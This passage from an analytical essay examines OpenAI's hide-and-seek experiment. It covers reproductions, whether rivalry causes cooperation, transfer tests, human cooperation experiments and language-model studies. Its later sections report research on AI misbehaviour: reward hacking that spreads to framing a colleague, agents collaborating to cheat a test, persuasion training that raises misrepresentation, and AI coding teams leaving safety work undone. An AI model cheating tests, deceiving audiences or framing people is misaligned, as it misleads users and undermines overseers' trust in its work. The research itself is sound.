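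| Study | Version of the game | Last phase reported | Cost | Author in common with the 2019 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Full game | Ramp defence | At least 4 A100 GPUs for training, plus hundreds of processes running the game | Yi Wu |
| Kanitscheider and Edwards | Enlarged quadrant, two against two | Ramp defence | About 40 million episodes in one run with a teacher | Ingmar Kanitscheider |
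| Chen and colleagues | Quadrant, two hiders against one seeker | Ramp defence | Half the experience of ordinary self-play | Yi Wu |
| Kamal and colleagues | Flying agents, no ramps | Fort building | About 2.3 million steps | None |

None of the four reports seeing box surfing or surf defence, which is unsurprising for three of them. Seekers that can fly don't need to surf, and in the quadrant environment ramp defence leaves the seekers nothing to ride. Chen and colleagues treat ramp defence as that game's equilibrium, from which neither side can gain by changing its play.

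Only Mei and colleagues ran a version in which box surfing was possible. They measured the time to ramp defence and describe the original experiment as having found four stages, so the absence of the last two phases from their results doesn't count as a failed attempt to reproduce them. At their best speed, 380 million episodes would take about 20 hours, so computing time alone need not have prevented a run of that length.

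### Agents that already know what a ramp is

In the *AgentGarten* report of October 2026, the players were copies of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that had finished training long before it saw the arena. One hider prepared the arena and then handed over to one seeker. Each player looked at computer-generated images from its own point of view and acted by writing short Python programs.

The players improved by keeping notes in a "playbook". After every round of five games, each role reviewed its programs and what it had seen, then added files for its successors to read before the next round. The playbooks started empty. Hiders were moving panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

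Dividing the 2019 episode counts for shelters and ramps by these numbers of games gives ratios of more than a million to one. *AgentGarten* comes close to presenting the result this way in its abstract, which describes "a substantial gain in learning efficiency", but it rightly rejects a direct ratio in its section on the experiment. OpenAI's agents began with random weights and had to learn from play how objects move, what blocks a line of sight and what a ramp does. GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of objects, tools and geometry from earlier training, and the count of 20 games excludes that training.

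The games also differ. In the newer one, the seeker takes its turn after the hider has finished, so it never has to chase a moving target, and each side has only one player, so there are no teammates to coordinate with. The newer agents did have a harder task in one respect, because they had to interpret images.

It is also hard to tell how much the playbooks helped. The hide-and-seek result comes from a single recorded run, and a model that knows about barricades might have built one by the fourth round without any notes. The report's other tests offer some indirect evidence that the playbooks helped. In four further simulated worlds, scores were higher in the fourth round than in the first, but each round had only one episode and progress wasn't always steady. A quarry loader, for example, scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100.

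"Emergent" can mean two things here, and the difference matters when the players have prior knowledge. In the weaker sense, a tactic is emergent if nobody programmed it or rewarded it directly. The pretrained seekers' use of ramps plausibly qualifies. In the stronger sense, the tactic must also be new to the learner and come from the game itself. The 2019 agents meet this standard, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't. Its training data may even have included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which news sites and research papers had been describing for seven years. Astra had to learn how to carry out a familiar idea with unfamiliar controls, which *AgentGarten* calls grounding.

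Prior knowledge also changes what we can infer from the order of the tactics. Shelters came before ramps in both experiments, but a pretrained seeker doesn't need to meet many shelters to work out that a ramp would get it over the wall. Ramp defence would be more informative, but *AgentGarten* doesn't report any. A pretrained hider could recognise that a loose ramp is dangerous and remove the ramp in its first game, before any seeker had touched it. This would be the same tactic as in phase 4, but the hider wouldn't have developed it in response to an opponent's progress.

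## Whether competition between teams caused cooperation within them

The lone hider in *AgentGarten* built shelters. In OpenAI's experiment, larger teams of hiders learned to divide their work while they competed against another team. This does not by itself show that the competition made them cooperate.

If competition between teams caused cooperation within them, hiders would divide their work less well with the same reward and equally difficult obstacles but no opposing team. The order of the phases gives some support to a different claim, that competition drives new tactics, but a new tactic need not involve cooperation, because a hider can lock a ramp alone. The claim that a shared reward drives cooperation is also different, because it could be true of a team with no opponents.

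*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* comes closest to claiming that competition caused cooperation when it lists "collaborative tool use" among the skills agents learn through competition and a reward for hiding or finding. When the paper discusses teamwork directly, it attributes teamwork to the team reward, under which "agents are required to collaborate in order to succeed".

### Hiders without team-mates

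Baker and colleagues also trained agents in simpler versions of the game and counted the phases that appeared.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 (hiders run away behind boxes) |
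| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 (hiders run away behind boxes) |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

In arenas with walls, a single hider and a single seeker went through all six phases, even when the number and shapes of the boxes were fixed. The progression therefore doesn't need team-mates. The paper's statement that agents "must learn to coordinate within their team" at every stage can only be true of teams with more than one member. Extra hiders do help: teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than lone hiders, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. But lone hiders also learned surf defence.

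The number of phases does not measure cooperation, because a team of one reached as many phases as the larger teams despite having nobody to cooperate with.

In arenas without walls, teams of one to three reached four phases, while teams of one reached only two. Team-mates may explain the difference, perhaps because a fort in the open needs a box on every side and a lone hider runs out of time. But larger teams also meant more seekers. A box twice as wide as its distance from the hider blocks a quarter of the horizon, so it can't hide the hider from two seekers more than 90 degrees apart. Running away behind a box may have failed against several seekers, which would have forced the hiders to find a better tactic. Varying the team size also made the games more diverse, which alone could have helped. Training lone hiders against one to three seekers would show how much of the difference came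 from the opponents.

Every version had an opposing team, yet the number of phases ranged from two to six, so competition alone is not sufficient for the full progression. Testing whether it is necessary would require a version without opponents.

Baker and colleagues read the results as evidence that more randomised arenas produce more phases. That fits the overall pattern, but nearly all the variation in the number of phases comes from the walls. With walls present, fixing the team size, the number of boxes and their shapes made no difference. Removing the walls reduced the number of phases by two for teams of one to three and by four for teams of one. Walls are also building material for forts, so an arena without them is less varied and harder to build in. The quadrant environment, with its fixed inner walls, still produced four phases, which suggests that the walls matter partly as material.

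### Agents rewarded for novelty

In their only comparison without opponents, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations. One version of this reward, count-based exploration, gives 0.1/√*N* for a situation the agent has reached *N* times, so the reward for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the reward for the first. The other, random network distillation, uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each situation into 64 numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers, and the agent's reward is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar situations.

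The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved during an episode. Count-based agents moved most when the method counted only the boxes' positions. When it also counted their rotation and velocity, or everything one to three agents could observe, movement fell, and the boxes moved much less. Random network distillation did slightly better than counting when both used the full set of observations.

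The count-based method sorts each measurement into 30 bins, so a single box has 900 possible positions on the floor. By a rough calculation, adding one angle and two components of velocity gives 30⁵, or 24.3 million, combinations. An agent can therefore find plenty of new situations by turning or nudging a box on the spot. Baker and colleagues conclude that in complex environments somebody has to choose by hand which measurements the method uses, whereas self-play doesn't require this choice.

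This is some evidence that opponents give agents a reason to use tools, but distance moved is a crude measure of useful behaviour. OpenAI also left ramps out of the arenas where it trained most of the novelty-seeking agents for later tests, so those agents couldn't have learned to use ramps.

The comparison provides no evidence about cooperation. Two of the three count-based versions had only one agent, and for the versions with up to three agents, the researchers describe movement but don't report any division of work. Removing the opponents also removed the task. Agents that earn nothing by hiding have no reason to build a fort together, so even if they had cooperated less, the missing task could explain it just as well as the missing opponents could.

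### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could test the causal claim by varying the opponents and the reward separately. Hiders would face seekers that either learn or follow a fixed program. Each hider would receive either the original team reward or an individual reward of +1 when that hider is out of sight and −1 when it isn't.

Removing the seekers would leave the hiders hidden at every step, with nothing to learn. Programmed seekers would preserve the task without learning or having a reward of their own. Researchers could make them about as difficult as the learning seekers by giving them ramp use and box surfing on the original schedule. Otherwise, hiders in the programmed condition would never have a reason to lock a ramp, and the experiment could not separate the effect of competition from that of difficulty.

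Four explanations predict different patterns in how often the hiders secure the ramps and finish a fort with the whole team inside before the seekers can move.

| What causes the cooperation | Learning seekers, team reward | Learning seekers, individual reward | Programmed seekers, team reward | Programmed seekers, individual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | High | High | Low | Low |
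| Shared reward | High | Low | High | Low |
| Only the two together | High | Low | Low | Low |
| A task that is easier to do jointly | High | High | High | High |

OpenAI trained its hiders only with learning seekers and a team reward, where all four explanations predict the same result.

The task itself could plausibly explain the hiders' cooperation. A seeker that gets into a fort can see everyone there, so even a hider rewarded only for its own safety benefits when the ramps are locked. Individually rewarded hiders might therefore divide the work much as the original ones did. The team reward should matter most when one hider can be safe at another's expense, for example by closing the fort before its team-mate is inside.

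There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that competition itself affects these agents. A hider's learning algorithm uses only the hider's observations, actions and rewards, and the value function's predictions. If the programmed seekers behaved exactly like the learning ones, the hiders' updates would be the same, whether or not the seekers were rewarded. But learning seekers can adapt to the weaknesses of these particular hiders, which a fixed schedule can't do, and they also train the network that both teams share. Giving each team its own network would remove the second difference, so the experiment would measure only the first.

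### Changing the reward while the opponent stays

Zhao and colleagues varied the reward in a hunting simulation and kept a learning opponent, the prey, throughout. After a kill, each predator's share of the reward was proportional to

(*d* + 1 − *k*)⁻ˢ,

where *d* is its distance from the kill, *k* is the smallest possible distance and *s* is what they call the selfish index. Take two predators, one as close as possible and the other one unit farther away. They split the reward equally at *s* = 0 and 80 to 20 at *s* = 2. At the highest of the seven values tested, 10,000, the closer one gets practically everything.

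The more selfish the predators were, the more prey they killed. Selfish groups' kills also rose in proportion to group size, whereas groups that shared equally did no better or got worse as they grew. Zhao and colleagues then took predators that had trained for 60,000 episodes with selfish rewards and trained them for another 60,000 with equal sharing. The predators made fewer kills even when moving carried no penalty, so free-riding to save effort can't explain the drop. A more likely reason is the credit assignment problem, since a predator's share no longer depended on its own actions.

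These results show that a group can hunt successfully without a shared reward. They are weaker evidence about cooperation, because one would also expect kills to grow in proportion to group size if the predators ignored each other. They also don't show that a team reward held the hiders back, because the predators had to divide a fixed reward and the hiders didn't.

Team-mates who share a reward and face a rival team don't always protect each other. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023), two teams of two played a survival game in which agents had to stay inside a safe zone. In some versions, one agent on each team often died early outside the zone while its team-mate survived much longer. The first death did not directly reduce the team's return, so the survivor had little to gain from preventing it. In hide-and-seek, the whole team of hiders loses its reward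 if one of them is seen. Such details of the reward may matter more than whether there is an opponent.

### Groups of people

Economists have tested more directly how rival groups affect people, usually with a public goods game. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the members. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns more by contributing nothing.

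In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008), Puurtinen and Mappes had 192 students play in groups of four that changed every round. Each student received 20 units per round and could contribute to a group pot, which the experimenters doubled. In the competitive version, they also paired the groups. The group that earned more gained twice the difference in earnings, and the other group lost the same amount. Students earned an average of 333 units over ten rounds with competition and 251 without it. Since each unit contributed adds one unit to the group's total earnings, these averages imply contributions of about 13 and 5 units per student per round. Contributions stayed nearly constant over the rounds with competition but declined without it.

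However, competition changed how much a student lost by contributing. Without competition, a student who put in one unit got only half a unit back. With it, the same contribution improved the group's result against its rival by enough to return the other half, so the student lost nothing. The students may have been responding to this change in what they lost rather than to the rivalry.

In *Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems*, Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport (2001) varied whether groups had a rival and how the winners shared their prize. Groups of four played 80 rounds, and each person had 50 tokens per round. In two of the three conditions, two groups competed for 208 tokens, and a group's chance of winning was its share of the two groups' combined contributions.

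| Condition | Contribution that self-interest predicts | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No rival and no prize | 0 | 13.6 |
| Rival, winners split the prize equally | 6.5 | 24.5 |
| Rival, winners split the prize by contribution | 45.5 | 39.3 |

The prediction of 6.5 tokens comes from weighing the cost of one more token against its benefit. As in the Finnish experiment, a contributor gets half of each token back and loses the other half. If all eight players contribute *x*, one extra token raises the group's chance of winning by 1/(16*x*). An equal share of the prize is 52 tokens, so the extra token is worth contributing as long as

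52/(16*x*) > 0.5,

which holds until *x* reaches 6.5.

Adding a rival and a prize raised the average contribution by about 11 tokens, and paying winners according to what they had contributed raised it by another 15. Individual incentives within the team therefore mattered at least as much as the contest, which doesn't fit well with the idea that rivalry makes people put the group first. Players who faced a rival and split the prize equally contributed 18 tokens more than self-interest predicts, but players with no rival exceeded their prediction by almost 14. With only one session of 16 students per condition, that difference of about 4 tokens is too small to interpret. No condition offered a prize without a rival, so it is also unclear whether the rival or the prize raised contributions.

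Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, included that condition. They recruited 2,828 people online for four studies, put them in groups of ten and gave each person 30 cents for a single decision. Some groups could win a prize by contributing more than a rival group, which then got nothing. Others could win it by beating the total that an earlier group had contributed, and the earlier group lost nothing if they did. From the second study on, a third set of groups could win by passing a randomly chosen target that involved no other group. The prize was 10 cents per person in the first three studies and the title "gold-star contributor" in the fourth.

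| Study | No prize | Prize for beating a rival | Prize for beating an earlier group's total | Prize for passing a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% | 70% | – |
| 2 | 54% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 59% | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| 4 | 58% | 71% | 72% | 72% |

The percentages are the average share of their money that people contributed. Prizes raised contributions in every study, and having a rival made no further detectable difference. With all four studies combined, Jordan and colleagues would probably have detected an extra effect of competition of five percentage points or more. Competition did reduce the concern participants reported for members of other groups, but they reported no more concern for their own group than people who had faced a target.

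This experiment is the best evidence on the causal claim because it is the only one of these experiments that separates the effect of a rival from the effect of the incentive a rival creates. It also suggests that the seekers in hide-and-seek might contribute by setting the level of effort the hiders must reach to be rewarded. A fort with a gap in it may bring the hiders almost no reward, while closing the gap can win them the whole game. But programmed seekers could set that level too.

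Unlike the targets in the study, a learning opponent keeps raising the level a team has to reach. Each person in the study made only one decision, so the results can't show whether a rising target sustains cooperation for longer than a fixed one. If it does, competition might matter to teamwork because it makes joint tasks harder, which is also how it helps explain the tactics.

The stakes may matter too. *Human cooperation by lethal group competition*, by Egas, Kats and colleagues, found that cooperation within groups lasted when the weakest groups were eliminated from the experiment. The paper contrasts this with earlier laboratory conflicts, where groups fought over luxuries rather than survival and the effect did not last. But the threat of elimination is itself a strong incentive. Repeating the experiment but eliminating every group below a fixed score, regardless of how other groups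 did, would show whether rivalry has any additional effect.

### Teams of language models

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) reports that rivalry between teams increases cooperation among AI agents. Six copies of a language model played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Players could meet the same opponent for several rounds and could end a match early.

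In the first condition, every agent played every other, with instructions to maximise its own score. In the second, the agents formed two teams of three, played only members of the other team and tried to maximise their team's score. In the third, they had teams but played everyone, and aimed for a high score for both themselves and their team. Each condition ran five times per model.

| Model | No teams | Teams, playing only rivals | Teams, playing everyone |
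|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Two of the three models cooperated most often when they had a rival team and also played their team-mates. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito was the exception because it understood the game less well. Its answers to questions about the matches support this.

The instructions changed along with the rivalry, though, and could explain the whole increase. When two team-mates play, their team gets 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. To maximize the team score, an agent should therefore always cooperate with a team-mate, even if there is no other team. For agents that played only rivals, the cooperation rate measures how often they cooperated with opponents, not with team-mates.

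Six of the 15 matches in the third condition were between team-mates. If all matches were equally long and Phi4 cooperated with rivals 13 per cent of the time, as it did when it played only rivals, it would have needed to cooperate with team-mates about 88 per cent of the time to reach 43 per cent overall. Tonini and Galke find that the increase in cooperation came mainly from matches within teams.

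First moves are harder to explain, because the agents didn't yet know which team their opponent was on. Phi4 cooperated on 43 per cent of first moves in the third condition and 29 per cent in each of the others. But an unknown opponent in the third condition had a 40 per cent chance of being a team-mate, which gave an agent with a team goal more reason to cooperate. A tournament with a team goal but no rival team would test this explanation.

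AI agents can also coordinate on a large scale without a rival team. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together for days to cheat on a test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

Teams that share a goal but have no rival sometimes leave important work undone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

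With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The gap didn't consistently grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

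In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues counted a team as having tested the software if any member did, which should have favoured the nine-agent teams. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing. The researchers did not assign these behaviours at random, so this can't prove that the lack of checking caused the gap. The link was also weaker in the news task.

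The coders did their assigned jobs but tended to leave other problems alone. Hiders have no assigned jobs, and they may have learned by training together to do whatever their team-mates left undone. The coders had not learned to do this as a team.

In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Neither did adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work. Making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and letting it change any file raised the average score by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the score rose by 32 points, which was enough for teams to match single agents without competing against a rival team.

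## What the agents could do outside the game

In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to drag boxes into place and lock them there. Baker and colleagues built five tests to see whether agents could use such skills for anything else. The tests took place in the same simulated world, with the same kinds of objects and the same actions. Training on hide-and-seek helped a little on three tests and not at all on the other two.

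### The five tests

| Test | Task | Time steps | How hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then predict how many went each way | 120 | Slightly worse than novelty-trained agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six connected rooms, lock it and go back to the start | 120 | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
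| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an unknown order, using ramps to cross between three rooms without doors | 120 | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Up to 240 | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with boxes | 150 | Same final reward as untrained agents, but slower to learn |

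The first three tests mainly test memory. In object counting, the simulation holds the agent in place while each box goes left or right at random. Always answering "three" would be right 31 per cent of the time. In sequential lock, the boxes lock only in a set order, which the agent has to find by trial and error. An agent that remembers its failed attempts needs seven tries on average, while one that picks at random among the unlocked boxes needs ten.

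For four of the tests, Baker and colleagues fine-tuned networks trained in hide-and-seek, giving the final layer new random weights and continuing training on the new task. One comparison group started the task with entirely random weights, and the other had first trained without opponents, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

In the object counting test, Baker and colleagues froze the agent's policy and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from its memory, so the test measured what the memory already contained.

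Each result in the table comes from three training runs, except for construction from blueprint, which had more variable results and used six. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning speed.

### Why so little carried over

The shelter result is the most surprising, because enclosing a cylinder closely resembles building a fort. The reward may have made earlier experience less useful. The simulation sends 100 rays from the walls towards the cylinder, and the agent loses 0.001 points per step for each ray that hits it, or up to 15 points per episode. A single box that blocks ten rays therefore improves the agent's score immediately. In hide-and-seek, a fort with a gap in it can bring no benefit, so agents get much less guidance while learning to build a complete one. This could explain why untrained agents did well, but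 not why they learned faster than agents that had already built forts.

Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". A person can use the same skill to push a crate into a doorway or around a cylinder, but in a hide-and-seek network, the weights that place boxes also handle team roles, seekers and the time left to prepare. Fine-tuning has to change some of this behavior without ruining the rest. OpenAI writes that the agents clearly could place objects precisely in the game but could not use the skill elsewhere after a small amount of new training. This leaves open whether more training would have been enough.

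The tests have no preparation phase, so Baker and colleagues set the inputs that describe it to zero, which may also have affected the results. In hide-and-seek, a zero presumably means that preparation is over and the seekers are free, which is when hiders stop building. An agent that had learned to build only while time remained would first have to unlearn that. Rerunning the shelter test with the preparation clock set to 96 steps would be an easy way to check.

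A more direct explanation for the object counting result than entanglement is that the agent's memory did not hold the number of hidden boxes in a form the classifier could use. Baker and colleagues conjecture that hide-and-seek training helped where agents could reuse what they had learned about representing the world, and that the other two tests required them to reuse skills. That conjecture fits object counting poorly, because an agent in the counting test doesn't act and nobody fine-tuned its policy.

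Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents from each of the six phases. On lock and return, performance rose with every phase, and agents from phase 6 did 20 per cent better than agents from phase 1. More play evidently improved their memory for places. On the two building tests, however, agents from phase 1, which had not yet learned to use any tools, scored about as well as later agents that had built forts and locked ramps over hundreds of millions of games.

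On object counting, however, agents from phase 1 did much better than both comparison groups and later agents, which had lost the ability. The unfavourable result in the table therefore depends on which phase the agents came from. Perhaps they lost it because running and chasing reward an agent for keeping track of things that vanish behind walls, and this matters less once hiders sit still in forts.

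### The dispute over significance

Experts whom Quanta Magazine interviewed in 2019 disagreed about how much the experiment mattered. Wojciech Jaśkowski saw nothing groundbreaking in the methods and doubted that the work was useful. Agents had already invented new strategies in Dota 2 and StarCraft, and he asked why the same thing in hide-and-seek should surprise anyone.

Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project at OpenAI before moving to Google, replied that hide-and-seek was different because the agents had room to grow and taught themselves to make their own tools. He found it hard to imagine a Dota or Go agent "jumping out of the game" to solve real-world tasks. A world with boxes, walls and ramps is closer to ours than a Go board is, but the agents gained little from what they had learned even in transfer tests set in that same world. The word "make" also overstates what the agents did.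 The hiders assembled forts, but the designers supplied the boxes and ramps, and no agent built a ramp.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work imitates evolution, which fits an animal to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to deal immediately with unfamiliar situations. The results look more like adaptation to a niche, though the niche was fairly broad, since the agents coped with a new random arena in every game. Even excellent scores on the five tests wouldn't have settled his question, because the agents could practise every task except counting before the researchers judged them.

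Bowen Baker, who helped design the project, saw parallels with evolution, in which one side's new skill puts pressure on the other, but he did not present the game as a reliable model of evolution. He described the agents as "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". Mordatch said the behaviour looked humanlike but acknowledged that the tests had not shown that the agents organised their knowledge as people do.

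### Only one agent at a time

Every transfer test uses a single agent, so the tests can't show whether hiders would share work with a partner on a new task, or whether agents trained to beat an opposing team would obstruct an unfamiliar agent.

The closest evidence about teams comes from hide-and-seek itself. Baker and colleagues tested teams of four to six hiders without further training, although the agents had trained only in teams of one to three. The hiders' reward fell gradually. If each hider stayed out of sight independently with probability 0.9, the expected reward per step would drop from 0.46 with three hiders to 0.06 with six. A gentler decline would suggest that the extra hiders were sharing a shelter, but it wouldn't show that they had helped to build it.

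A better test would put two agents in the blueprint task with four sites to fill. OpenAI trained some agents in teams and others one against one. If pairs of team-trained agents went to different sites more often in their first few games than pairs trained one against one, some of their teamwork would have carried over. To test for aggression, researchers could give each agent its own site and its own reward, provide plenty of spare boxes, and count how often one agent took boxes from the other's site when loose ones were nearer.

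### Competitive games and reasoning

Language models are easier to test outside a game, because they can attempt almost any task that someone can write down. In the *SPIRAL* experiments, models trained by playing noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The average score of the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning then rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, although its training included no such problems. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model averaged 39.7 per cent.

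This is much better transfer than OpenAI found, but the models had very different starting points. Qwen3-4B-Base has about 2,500 times as many parameters as a hide-and-seek agent, and it had already been trained on a great deal of text, including mathematics. Playing games may mainly have improved its use of what it had already learned. Across six games against a Gemini model, the version without game training won 18.7 per cent of the time on average and the game-trained version 59.5 per cent, but a version tuned to follow instructions won 57.6 per cent. Game training also improved reasoning much less in a model that had already been trained heavily on reasoning, whose average score rose from 60.4 to 61.8 per cent.

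OpenAI expected that more diverse environments would produce skills that transfer better. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this in language models. A language model wrote new two-player games, and a large model played them against itself. A smaller model then learned by imitating the large one. With the amount of play held constant, the smaller model's average on 13 reasoning tests rose from 59.1 per cent with four families of games to 63.5 per cent with 23. Competition contributed less than imitation did. Further training by self-play raised the averages of four models by only 0.3 to 2.8 points.

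A control run by Li and colleagues suggests why the 2019 agents' skills transferred so poorly. They trained the smaller model to imitate only the large model's moves, without its written reasoning. The smaller model's average fell to 28.8 per cent, down from 45.5 per cent before any of this training. Some of the fall must come from learning to answer without working things out. Still, the reasoning is what helped on other tasks, since a model can apply it to a poker hand or an equation. The hide-and-seek agents learned moves and had no language in which to reason about them.

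Both experiments used only competitive games for two players. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing teamwork. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, simplified poker or Mini Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players share every point. They then put the models into two existing systems where several copies solve mathematics and science problems together. The copies argue against each other in one system and cooperate in the other. Models trained on the competitive games did especially well in the debate system, and the model trained on Mini Hanabi did especially well in the cooperative one.

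That pattern is what one would expect if dispositions to compete or cooperate carried over, but part of it may be because the model trained on noughts and crosses just became better at solving problems. In the debate system, it averaged 75.0 per cent, compared with 72.5 for the original model. It gained about as much working alone, averaging 63.5 per cent compared with 60.7. Yuan and colleagues also saw this model improve at Mini Hanabi, a cooperative game, while it trained only on noughts and crosses, a competitive one. They attribute this to general skills such as planning over several turns.

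### Training to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined whether training a model to win also changes how honest it is. Qwen and Llama models with eight billion parameters wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning message. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The tests used 1,024 new items of each kind.

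| Model and task | Gain in win rate over an even contest, in points | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
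| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm increased in most cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The relative increases look dramatic partly because the starting rates were low. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. In Llama's posts, it fell. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won hardly any more often, so dishonesty did not increase only where it came with more success.

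These results provide little evidence about whether the behavior carries over to other tasks, because El and Zou tested the models on the same three kinds of writing used in training. The models also didn't face a rival that learned. Both competing messages in training came from the same model, which was shaped by the audience's approval. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check a claim about silicone. In hide-and-seek, the hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes that seekers rode into their forts, but the simulated customers never learned to distrust a sales pitch.

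### Training that rewards exploits

Box surfing raises the question of whether an agent that earns reward through an exploit becomes more likely to misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to cheat on programming tasks, which researchers call reward hacking, also behaved badly on unrelated tests.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. They gave the models programming problems that could be passed using any of three cheats. In one version, they described the cheats in the instructions and asked the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described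 the cheats. Control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled.

In the first version, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though they were asked not to. In the second version, only the two Olmo models did. Misbehaviour elsewhere was much less consistent. The Olmo models from the second version misbehaved in 5.7 to 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged over six tests. In the run with the highest average, about 85 per cent of the score came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so 65 per cent of the time. The control for that run had also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour.

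Golechha and colleagues also found that, in two of the four models, reading the documents about the cheats raised the misbehaviour score before the models had earned any reward for cheating. When they accidentally combined the documents with the instructions, three models misbehaved more than they had originally, but the largest misbehaved less.

A language model is trained on many descriptions of cheating and of the lying and blame-shifting that often go with it, so learning one of these behaviors could plausibly make the others more likely. The 2019 agents had no such associations. They were never instructed not to ride boxes, and they had encountered only boxes, ramps, walls and one another.
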